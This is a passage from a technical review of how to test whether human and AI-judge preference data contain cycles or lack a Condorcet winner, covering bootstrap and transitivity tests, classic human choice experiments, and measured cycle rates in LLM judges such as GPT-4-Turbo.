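Xing proves that a Bradley–Terry model can fit a set of win rates perfectly if and only if the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In real data the sum is almost never zero, so researchers need to know how large a sum chance alone would produce.

A parametric bootstrap uses simulation to estimate how much misfit to expect if a Bradley–Terry model were true. Researchers fit the model to the real votes and calculate its misfit. They then use the fitted model to generate many artificial datasets, with the same number of votes for each pair as in the real data, and calculate their misfit in the same way. If only 1% of the artificial datasets fit as badly as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. Xing used 2,000 artificial datasets in a test of chatbot votes, and measured misfit by the share of variation in the log-odds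 that no set of scores can reproduce.

A small p-value is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but it does not establish that there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose the data contain a cycle: 60 of 100 people prefer a to b, 70 of 100 prefer b to c, and 55 of 100 prefer c to a. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 0.20, and they sum to 1.45. Under the fitted model, fewer than one simulated dataset in 10,000 would have a sum this far from zero. But the missing winner depends on the 55 to 45 vote between c and a, and a fair coin gives at least 55 heads in 100 tosses 18% of the time. A small majority of the population may well prefer a to c, in which case a is the Condorcet winner.

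Chawla and colleagues use a bootstrap that does not assume the Bradley–Terry formula. They calculate each option's average win rate and fit a curve that predicts the result of a contest from the difference between the two averages. The curve must never fall and must equal one half when the averages are equal, but it is otherwise unrestricted. They then simulate votes from the curve and measure how far each triple falls short of strong transitivity. The method is approximate, and by their derivation it works best when the underlying scores are close together. A rejection suggests that no single score with independent noise can explain the choices. This is a broader conclusion than a rejection of Bradley–Terry, but it can still occur even when every majority preference fits a single ranking.

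### A confidence statement for "no winner"

To show that there is no Condorcet winner, researchers have to show that every option loses at least one contest. A simple way is to take each option's worst result and test whether it could be a chance departure from a tie. Because they pick the worst result after seeing the data, they should divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of rivals. With three options, each has two rivals, so its worst defeat must be significant at the 2.5% level.

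The researchers do not need a further correction for the number of options. If some option is unbeaten, they can conclude that every option is beaten only by wrongly rejecting that one, which happens at most 5% of the time.

In the example above, b and c each have a statistically significant defeat, but a does not. If the same percentages came from 1,000 votes per pair, a would have one too, and the researchers could reject the possibility of a Condorcet winner. An observed 60–40 defeat passes the 2.5% test with about 100 votes, a 55–45 defeat needs about 400, and a 51–49 defeat needs about 9,600. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true defeat of a given size, researchers need about twice as many votes. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, show that the number of votes needed must grow with the inverse square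 of the margin. They also point out that when an option is nearly tied with the Condorcet winner, ruling it out through a clear defeat by a third option can take far fewer votes.

Tuynman and Mathieu (2026), in *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems*, develop tests that let researchers check the results as votes arrive. The tests use e-values, which measure the evidence against a hypothesis and have an expected value of at most one if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that a sequence of their e-values ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Researchers could test the hypothesis "this option is the Condorcet winner" for each option, and declare that there is no winner once every option's e-value has reached 20. The method assumes that every pair of options gets the same number of votes.

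Finding no significant cycle is not evidence of transitivity, since there may be too few votes to detect one. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore starts from the assumption that weak transitivity fails, and rejects it only if the votes are far enough from every possible cycle. For each triple, the test measures how strongly the votes count against the majority reversals needed to create a cycle. To reject at the 5% level, the smallest value over all triples must exceed 4.23, however many options there are. With three options in a consistent order and 100 votes per pair, three 61 to 39 results just pass and three 60 to 40 results just fail.

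Together, the two kinds of test sort prompts into those with no winner, those with transitive majorities and those that remain undecided. Toyoda's test is stricter than necessary for showing that a prompt has a Condorcet winner, because a prompt can have one without having transitive majorities. Researchers who test many prompts also have to allow for false positives. If 1,000 prompts all have a winner, testing each at the 5% level may wrongly classify up to about 50 as having none.

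### What common datasets cannot show

RLHF datasets often contain two responses per prompt and one judgment between them. Testing for a cycle requires at least three responses, so these prompts can't be tested, even with more votes on the same pair. A preference model trained on many such prompts can predict the missing comparisons, but any cycle among its predictions may come from the model rather than from people's preferences.

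Adding responses is not enough if the comparisons do not form a loop. Suppose annotators compare a with b, b with c, and c with d. Whatever the results, researchers can choose a score for a, then a score for b that fits the first result, and so on, until the scores fit every win rate perfectly. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), Singh and Davidov prove that their measure of misfit is zero for any set of comparisons without a loop, so it cannot detect a cycle in such data.

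An annotator who ranks four responses, or rates each out of ten, cannot express a cycle, because the format forces the responses into an order. The resulting pairs look like separate comparisons in a dataset, but they are transitive by construction. Average ratings from several people are also transitive, since each response gets a single number. Rankings from many annotators can reveal cycles in a population, though not in any one person's judgments, if the researchers keep the rankings separate. As the three groups in the opening example showed, consistent rankings can combine into cyclic majorities.

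Some collection methods assume transitivity to save money. Amidei describes software that skips the comparison between a and c once an annotator has preferred a to b and b to c, and records a preference for a over c. This is sensible for collecting a ranking if annotators are known to be consistent, but the resulting data cannot be used to test whether they are.

Leaderboard votes contain cycles because the platform compares many chatbots. But each vote usually concerns a different prompt, and pooling prompts can create or remove cycles. Xing adds that the results depend on which pairs the platform chose to compare.

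### A dataset that would answer the question

To measure how often a von Neumann winner has to randomize, researchers would need several responses to each prompt and votes from many annotators on every pair of responses. The responses should come from the model developers intend to train, because finding a winner among responses from very different models is weak evidence that similar responses would have one. The prompts should be a random sample of what users ask, and results for factual and opinion questions should be reported separately.

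Five responses form ten pairs. If 500 people judged all ten, giving 5,000 judgments per prompt, a 55% defeat would just pass the stricter threshold needed when each response has four rivals. With 400 prompts, researchers could then measure a missing-winner share of around 10% to within about three percentage points, not counting errors in classifying each prompt. That would take two million judgments, but researchers could avoid many of them by starting with 100 people per prompt and adding more only where the result remained unclear.

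If each person judged every pair, the data would also show whether a cycle comes from disagreement between people or from inconsistent individuals. Annotators should see each pair in both orders equally often and be able to declare a tie. Chawla and colleagues used much of this design for language models, with every pair in both orders, four wordings of the instructions and repeated samples. For a human population, the repetitions have to come from different people.

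The researchers should also report how much a missing winner matters. They can find each response's largest margin of defeat and take the smallest of these. This is the largest margin by which the best fixed choice can lose, and randomizing improves the guaranteed result by exactly that amount. In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 55%, the figure is 0.1, because a loses to c by that margin and the other two responses have worse defeats. When the figure is close to zero, as in the earlier near-tie, a missing winner makes little practical difference.

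## What experiments with human judges show

Some experiments ask one person to choose between the same options many times, and others pool the choices of many people. Only pooled choices show whether a population has a Condorcet winner, but the best-known research is on individuals, and much of it uses options designed to provoke cycles.

### Gambles built to provoke cycles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) begins with a rule that sensible people might use. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two applicants' IQ scores differ by three points or less, she picks the more experienced one. Suppose applicants A, B and C score 120, 122 and 124, and A has the most experience and C the least. She prefers A to B and B to C for their experience, but C to A because their scores differ by four points.

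To see whether people really choose like this, Tversky designed five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were next to each other in the list, and the one with the better chance when they were far apart.

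Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair, with other gambles mixed in to make the repetition harder to notice. The first participant's choices were:

| Row chosen over column | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
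| b | 25% | – | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | 30% | 15% | – | 80% | 60% |
| d | 55% | 35% | 20% | – | 85% |
| e | 85% | 60% | 40% | 15% | – |

Every gamble beats two others and loses to two, so there is no Condorcet winner. Five of the ten triples are cyclic, the most that five options allow. The best fixed choice is gamble b, which still loses to gamble a 75% of the time. By the raw percentages, seven of the eight participants had no Condorcet winner. Tversky rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level for five of them, and noted that all the violations were in the predicted direction, which random choices would not explain.

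Twenty choices per pair is still a thin record. To pass the previous section's test for a missing winner, each of the five gambles would need a defeat of at least 16 choices to 4, and no participant's data meet that standard. Participants 1 and 6 came closest, each with one gamble whose worst defeat was only 15 to 5. (The test is cautious, since it considers one pair at a time and ignores the predicted pattern.)

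The results also can't show how common such choices are, because Tversky selected the participants. In a follow-up, 36 other students chose from three sets of gambles in a single session, and Tversky counted how many met the criterion he had used to select the original eight. Thirteen met it with the original gambles, six when the chances differed more, and eight when the prizes differed less. Someone flipping coins would have a 5 in 32 chance of meeting it, so about six of 36 would meet it by luck. Only the count for the original gambles was clearly higher than that. A person could also meet the criterion without a cycle, by consistently ranking the gambles e, a, b, c, d.

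Tversky's second experiment is closer to judging text, because the options differed in several qualities at once. Students chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected participants, keeping 15 of 36, and adjusted the profiles to the size of difference each student seemed to ignore. In the final test, 30.7% of triples were cyclic, close to the 30.2% predicted by the threshold rule. Noise would have produced about 19.9% even with transitive majorities, because each student judged each pair only three times.

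None of these students noticed that their choices were intransitive. After seeing the record, one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but then called the threshold rule a reasonable way to choose.

### Intransitive or only variable?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person can produce these percentages without having an intransitive preference. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place, so her rankings rotate like those of the three groups in the opening example. As a result, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

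Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether any mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. Every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. At least P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − 1 of the rankings must do both, so

P(x ≻ z) ≥ P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − 1.

This is the triangle inequality. With up to five options, a mixture of consistent rankings can explain the choices if and only if every triple satisfies it. The test and Tversky's can disagree in either direction, as a second adviser shows:

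| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majorities transitive? | Could be a mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | No | Yes |
| Second adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | Yes | No |

The second adviser is inconsistent, because consistency would require choosing A over C at least 80% of the time. Even so, A is that adviser's Condorcet winner, while the first adviser's choices are perfectly consistent but have no Condorcet winner.

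When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, six of the eight participants violated at least one triangle inequality, but only participant 3 did so significantly. That student chose a over d 60% of the time and d over e every time. If these choices came from consistent rankings, every ranking that put a above d also put a above e, so the student should have chosen a over e at least 60% of the time. The student did so only 25% of the time.

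Part of the dispute is about statistics. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong distribution for the test statistic, and that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the correct one. A Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 supported Tversky, though it didn't consider mixtures of rankings.

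The 2011 paper also reports a new experiment with 18 University of Illinois students, whom the researchers did not select based on their choices. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets of five. One set updated Tversky's prizes for inflation, one had cash prizes and equal expected values, and one offered gift certificates for things like coffee or paperbacks. Only two of the 54 data sets significantly violated the triangle inequalities, both from the same student. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations drawn uniformly from all possible violations. It must be less likely to detect small violations, because they look much like consistent choices.

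The experiment also provides cycle rates for unselected people. Each student went through the ten pairs of a set 20 times, which gives 200 triples per set. When the published counts are added up, 11% of triples were cyclic for each set of cash gambles and 2.7% for the gift certificates, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. These counts predicted the test results poorly. The student with significant violations had 46 cyclic triples in the second cash set, while another student had 49, and that student's choices fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly.

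Forced choices may have inflated the cycle counts. Participants could not say that two gambles were equally good, so those with no preference had to pick one arbitrarily, and arbitrary picks produce cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that future studies let people express indifference.

The von Neumann winner depends only on the preference matrix, not on why a judge's choices vary. If developers trained a model on the first adviser's choices alone, the matrix would be cyclic and the solution would be a mixture, however sensible her reasons. Tversky's definition is therefore the relevant one here, even if the other test is a better check on whether a person is irrational. But the training data in this example leave out where she was teaching. If the model were given that information, it could choose the best place for her every day without randomizing.

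### Replies and later experiments

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questioned the assumption that a person draws a new ranking at random for every choice. The alternative is that people have true preferences and make occasional errors when reporting them. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions because percentages for separate pairs don't show which choices occur together. For example, a person might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a on half of all days, and the reverse on the others. Every pair would come out at 50%, so the triangle inequalities would hold even though the person's preferences were cyclic every day. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain their data.

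Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have had mixed results. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) lists several studies that did not reproduce the pattern he found, including Birnbaum and Gutierrez's *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007). Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* is more favourable to Tversky. It describes a review of six replications that fitted a model to each participant's choices. The model compares gambles one feature at a time and can produce either transitive or intransitive choices. It fitted most participants very well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted.

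Different gambles can produce cycles more reliably. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based theirs on a paradox about which of two lotteries is likelier to pay more. For example, suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

All three lotteries pay 5 on average, but A pays more than B with probability 5/9, B more than C with probability 5/9, and C more than A with probability 5/9. Anyone who picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna used lotteries designed on this principle and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preferences, even after they considered whether variable but transitive preferences could explain the results.

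Individual people can make cyclic choices, and many do when given certain options. But these experiments deliberately compare closely matched options, so their cycle rates are a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary prompts.

### A majority cycle among 62 students

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, predicted that people who judge by several criteria will have circular preferences. The study asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners:

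| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Each partner is better than one of the others on two of the three criteria. Later accounts of the study give the votes as 39 to 23 for x over y, 57 to 5 for y over z, and 33 to 29 for z over x. The majority preferences of these 62 students therefore formed a cycle, with no Condorcet winner. The von Neumann winner assigns probability 72% to x, 6% to y and 22% to z.

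The cycle depends on the contest between z and x, which z won by only 33 votes to 29. A fair coin gives at least 33 heads in 62 tosses about 35% of the time, so x could easily be the Condorcet winner in the population the students came from. Randomizing would also have gained little over always choosing x, which got 47% of the votes against z and beat y comfortably.

By the same accounts, 17 of the students made cyclic choices themselves, all in the same direction as the group. Without these students, y is the Condorcet winner, beating x by 23 votes to 22 and z by 40 to 5, so the group's cycle depended on them.

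Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 sets of pooled choices from earlier studies, including May's. Twelve sets violated the triangle inequalities, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. This suggests that any cycles usually had majorities small enough for consistent people to produce by disagreeing. Such people can form a cycle of three only if its majorities average no more than two-thirds. A cycle of two-thirds majorities therefore passes the test, so passing doesn't show that a group had a Condorcet winner.

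### Crowdsourced judgments of web pages

Of these experiments, the one in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* is the closest to rating a language model's responses. Crowdworkers saw a search query and two web pages and chose the more relevant page. The study covered 12 queries with 12 pages each, which gives 66 pairs and 220 triples per query. At least three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

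When workers had to choose one page, 96% of triples were transitive on average, with a range of 91% to 100% across queries. Of the 2,640 triples, 97 were cyclic. An earlier study by Carterette and co-authors found that 99% were transitive, but a single trained judge, out of six, compared all three pairs in each triple, so the result reflected each judge's own consistency. In the crowdsourced study, different people usually judged the three pairs, so a cycle could come from disagreement between them or from having only three votes per pair.

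The choice of pages also made cycles less likely. The researchers drew four pages from each of three relevance grades that expert assessors had assigned. If workers always put a higher-grade page first, a cycle could occur only among pages of the same grade, and just 12 of the 220 triples have all three pages in one grade. Responses from one language model are probably much closer in quality than these pages, so a similar study of responses should find more cycles from noise alone.

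We also can't tell from the 96% figure how many queries lacked a Condorcet winner. One query had no cycles, so it had a winner. The other 11 had between 2 and 21 cyclic triples, and any of these counts could occur with or without a winner. The number of queries without a winner could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 11 of the 12.

### Why ties change the picture

When workers could also declare two pages equivalent, the share of transitive triples fell to 75%. This looks like a large increase in inconsistency, but the breakdown by number of ties, summed over the 12 queries, suggests otherwise:

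| Ties in the triple | Triples | Transitive | Every page beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 566 | 98% | 11 |
| One | 1,296 | 90% | 0 |
| Two or three | 778 | 32% | 0 |

Most of the failures were in triples with at least two ties. If workers judge a tied with b and b tied with c, transitivity requires them to judge a tied with c too. But two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, as with Tversky's employer and the IQ scores. The study's own analysis supports this explanation, because the workers disagreed mainly about how small a difference had to be to count as a tie.

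Only an ordinary cycle leaves all three options beaten, and 11 of the 2,640 triples (0.4%) were ordinary cycles. Forced choices had produced 97. Allowing ties made the judgments look much less transitive, but it removed most of the cycles, probably because many of them had come from arbitrary choices between pages of similar relevance.

Random answers are less often transitive when ties are allowed, which explains part of the gap between 96% and 75%. Amidei's measure corrects for this by subtracting the chance rate from the observed rate and dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. It gives 0.84 for the forced choices and 0.52 for the judgments with ties, so a gap remains after the correction, though Amidei recommends the measure only for judgments with ties. The count of triples in which every page loses to another is more useful than either percentage for studying the von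 Neumann winner, because a tie at the top does not force that winner to be a mixture of pages.

### Disagreement is not a cycle

Researchers often report how much annotators disagree, but frequent disagreement doesn't mean there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses a, b, c, d and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Every pair then splits 60–40, and two randomly chosen people agree on a pair only 52% of the time, barely more often than two coin flips. Response a is still the Condorcet winner, and the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on a.

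A cycle among people with consistent preferences requires them to disagree in a rotating pattern, as in the three-group example. An even split between two camps with opposite rankings produces only ties.

Workers in the web-page study often disagreed, yet only 4% of triples were cyclic. For forced choices, Fleiss' kappa was 0.498, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Since workers chose the two positions about equally often, this means that two workers judging the same pair agreed about 75% of the time.

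Noise could account for all of those cycles. If every pair had a majority of the same size, 75% agreement would imply that about 85% of workers were on the majority side. A vote of three workers would then find the true majority about 94% of the time. By the formula q(1 − q) from the previous section, a population with a consistent order would appear to have cycles in about 5.5% of triples, slightly more than the study found. This check is rough because the real majorities surely varied in size, but it leaves little reason to think the underlying majorities were cyclic.

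Workers agreed less when they could declare ties (kappa of 0.253), even though cycles almost disappeared. Developers who used low agreement between workers to decide which prompts need randomized answers would therefore pick many prompts that have a clear winner.

### Human judgments of long answers

None of these experiments had people compare several responses from a language model to the same prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of long answers to about 300,000 questions, but it tests only AI judges for transitivity. It doesn't report a cycle rate for the human labels or the share of questions without a Condorcet winner.

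For much of the dataset, testing the human labels for cycles would be pointless. The largest source is a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, in which one comment is labeled better than another if it has a higher score despite appearing later. Because each comment has a single score, these labels can never form a cycle. About 70% of the sample used to evaluate AI judges came from this source. The rest came from direct comparisons, including votes on chatbot answers.

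On this sample, a simple model that compared two answers by a weighted sum of nine quality ratings predicted the human preference 68% of the time, about as often as the best AI judge tested (69%). Like any single score, a weighted sum can't represent a cycle. But the model's accuracy is only limited evidence that people's preferences rarely contain cycles, because most of the labels it had to predict could not have contained any.

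## What experiments with AI judges show

Many developers train language models on verdicts from AI judges instead of human annotators, a practice called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). If those verdicts form cycles, a method that aims at the von Neumann winner will randomize because of the judge, regardless of what people prefer. Published rates of intransitivity in AI judges range from under 1% to 68%, largely because researchers count different things. Studies that count only cycles report rates from under 1% to about 15%.

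### Ties in an early study

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both long out of date. They used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. The judge compared each pair of answers four times, twice in each order. Each time, they recorded the probability that the judge would choose one answer or the other, then averaged the four results into a preference between 0 and 1.

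They chose four sets of three chatbots and checked, prompt by prompt, whether the judge's three preferences were transitive. In the main analysis they treated any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. An appendix repeats the count without this rule:

| Chatbots A, B and C | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
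| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The higher figures consist mostly of violations that involve ties and leave some answer unbeaten. Without ties, only a cycle can violate transitivity, so those columns show how often the three answers had no Condorcet winner. For GPT-4-Turbo this happened on between 2 and 23 of the 805 prompts. (The paper's list of intransitive outcomes includes two that are in fact transitive. This looks like a misprint. One of them, where B beats A and both beat C, must be common, and counting it would have given far higher rates.)

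GPT-3.5-Turbo looks almost as inconsistent as a coin-flipper when preferences near 0.5 count as ties, but about as consistent as GPT-4-Turbo when they don't. It chose mainly by position, so averaging the two orders brought most of its preferences close to 0.5, inside the tie band. Without the band, even a tiny preference counts as a win. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as one towards longer answers, determined these tiny preferences. A bias towards length cannot create a cycle, because answers can be ranked by length. A judge can therefore have a low cycle rate even if it can't tell good answers from bad.

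The study also averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts and compared 20 chatbots. None of the 1,140 triples formed a majority cycle, so at least one chatbot beat or tied all the others. Cycles appeared, but rarely, when the researchers used a single call with the answers in random order. In one cycle, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

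The averaged win rates still did not fit a single score exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's answers drew with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat those of Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. Discrepancies like this make leaderboards depend on the choice of baseline. When the researchers used each chatbot in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position in all 20 rankings. The von Neumann winner among the chatbots would still not have needed to randomize.

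### Newer judges

*LFQA-HP-1M* counts only cycles, and reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Coin flips would produce 25%, or 33% if the rates exclude the triples that the study treats as untestable, so Gemini's verdicts contained roughly half as many cycles as random ones would. The study prompted each judge three times per pair and took the majority verdict, which reduces random variation but does not remove position bias unless the order of the answers also changes. Swapping the order lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and Llama's by 1.7, and raised GPT-4o's by 0.5. The two judges with more cycles were also more sensitive to order, but three judges are too few to establish a pattern.

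*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the most recent proprietary judges. It defines the Cycle Incidence Rate as the share of prompts on which the judge's verdicts contain at least one cycle, standardized at four responses per prompt. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The judges declared ties in about 8% of comparisons, and a tie could not be part of a cycle.

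Coin flips would produce a cycle among four responses 63% of the time, so these judges were far from random. But they were not clearly more consistent than GPT-4-Turbo. Four responses contain four triples, of which at most two can be cyclic. If we ignore ties, 5.0% of prompts with a cycle means that between 1.3% and 2.5% of triples were cyclic, which falls within GPT-4-Turbo's range. (The comparison is rough, because the prompts and responses were different and Xu and colleagues averaged four calls per pair.)

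The Cycle Incidence Rate also does not show how often a Condorcet winner was missing. The prompts came from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and each had one response labelled as best and three labelled as worse. Some of the cycles may have involved only the three worse responses, so the share of prompts on which every response lost to another could be anywhere from zero to that rate.

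A simple noise model gives a better idea of the likely share. Suppose that the judge has a consistent order for the four responses, never declares a tie, and gets each comparison wrong with the same small probability. An error rate of 1.7% is enough to produce cycles on 5.0% of prompts and leave about 3.4% with no winner in the recorded verdicts. At an error rate of 2.9%, these shares rise to 8.2% and about 5.6%. Yet every prompt would have a winner if the researchers repeated the comparisons often enough.

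### A rate of 68 percent

The highest published non-transitivity figure is 67.96%, which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ELSPR* for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. They had the model compare seven chatbots' answers to AlpacaEval prompts, showing it each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed with the order.

The rate comes from a graph in which an arrow runs from the loser to the winner of each pair, and arrows run in both directions for a tie. It is the share of answers that belonged to a group of three or more in which a path of arrows led from every answer to every other, excluding groups whose members all tied.

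One tie can put many answers into a group. Suppose the judge ranks seven answers in a consistent order, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on which comes first, which counts as a tie. A path of arrows runs from the worst answer through the others to the best, and the tie connects the best back to the worst. All seven answers therefore count as non-transitive, although the best one beats five rivals and ties with the sixth. A judge that always picked whichever answer came first would tie every pair and get a rate of zero. The 68% is therefore not comparable with the cycle rates above and does not measure how many prompts lacked a Condorcet winner.

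### Position bias and close contests

To find out how much of the intransitivity position bias causes, Xu and colleagues separated the prompts on which the judge's verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped from the rest. For the three closely matched chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo favoured the same answer in both orders on only about 60% of prompts for any given pair. All three of its verdicts were stable on 217 of the 805 prompts. Only one of those 217 was intransitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave at least one unstable verdict on more than 96% of prompts.

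Position bias is a plausible cause of the cycles, but the comparison alone cannot establish that. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a judge is more likely to be swayed by their order and also more likely to make the random errors that produce cycles. The prompts with stable verdicts are probably the ones whose answers differ more clearly in quality. The same problem affects the study's finding that intransitivity rises with the size of the order effect.

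Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's criteria also cause some of the intransitivity, since it sometimes occurs even when every verdict is stable. They suggest that when the answers are similar, the judge may weigh different qualities in different comparisons, producing a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. However, in the set where this should be most common, only one prompt out of 217 provides evidence of it.

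GPT-4-Turbo's rate of actual cycles rose from 0.25% when the chatbots were far apart in quality to 2.86% when all three were close. Across all triples of the 20 chatbots, intransitivity was highest where their benchmark win rates were nearly equal. But random error and shifting criteria would both produce this pattern. Telling them apart requires repeating the same comparison many times with the order and wording held fixed.

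### Which remedies reduce intransitivity

Order switching, which averages a judge's results over both answer orders, reduced intransitivity in the stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo, by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. The reduction was smallest when the chatbots were closely matched. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, order switching slightly increased the number of violations because it turned choices driven by position into near-ties, and the main analysis counts many combinations of ties as violations.

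Xu and colleagues also tried six sets of instructions on the three close chatbots. Some gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the answers. Others asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and two of these also allowed ties. The table gives the number of prompts out of 805:

| Instructions | All three verdicts stable | Intransitive, with near-ties as ties | Intransitive, without that rule |
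|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct verdict, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Chain of thought | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Chain of thought, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Chain of thought, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Chain of thought, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist made almost no difference to direct verdicts. Chain of thought reduced position bias but more than doubled intransitivity. The researchers suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict. A more mechanical explanation is that a model often gives its verdict with near certainty after writing out an argument. If it gives opposite verdicts in the two presentation orders, both with near certainty, their average is very close to 0.5, and which side of 0.5 it falls on is almost arbitrary.

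Allowing ties appears to do the most harm, but this depends on the measure. Without the checklist, it reduced the count from 153 to 144 under the tie rule but raised it from 47 to 92 without the rule. When the judge can declare ties, the last column includes more than cycles, because declared ties can also violate transitivity.

*Voting with the Graph*, which does count only cycles, found fewer of them when the judge was encouraged to declare ties. Two of its prompts list the same criteria for judging responses, but the first tells the judge to find a winner wherever possible and the second to declare a tie when in doubt. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the second prompt cut the Cycle Incidence Rate from 5.7% to 2.3%. The human judgments of web pages showed the same pattern, with more violations of transitivity but far fewer cycles. Qwen3-32B's measured accuracy also fell under the second prompt,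 from 82.0% to 76.8%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether a tie counts as an error.

### Several orderings in one judge

Chawla and colleagues had models repeat each comparison many times, which is needed to separate random error from shifting criteria. They tested seven open-weight models, including two released in 2026, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Each of the four tasks had 50 items: jokes, US cities to compare by population, radioactive isotopes to compare by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit, from the Moral Machine experiment on human moral judgments. The models chose one item from every possible pair.

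The bootstrap test described earlier rejected the hypothesis of a single noisy ordering in nearly every combination of model and task. The researchers then repeated the test within each combination of prompt wording and presentation order, holding both fixed. All of these tests were significant at the 5% level, so position bias and changes of wording cannot fully explain the violations.

In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These three choices form a cycle, but one of the other 47 items could still be the Condorcet winner. The test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which can also occur when there is a Condorcet winner. The study does not count how often there was none.

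The violations varied widely in size. The researchers measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged over triples, and subtracted the shortfall that a single noisy ordering would produce. The typical excess was about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, statistically significant but too small to matter.

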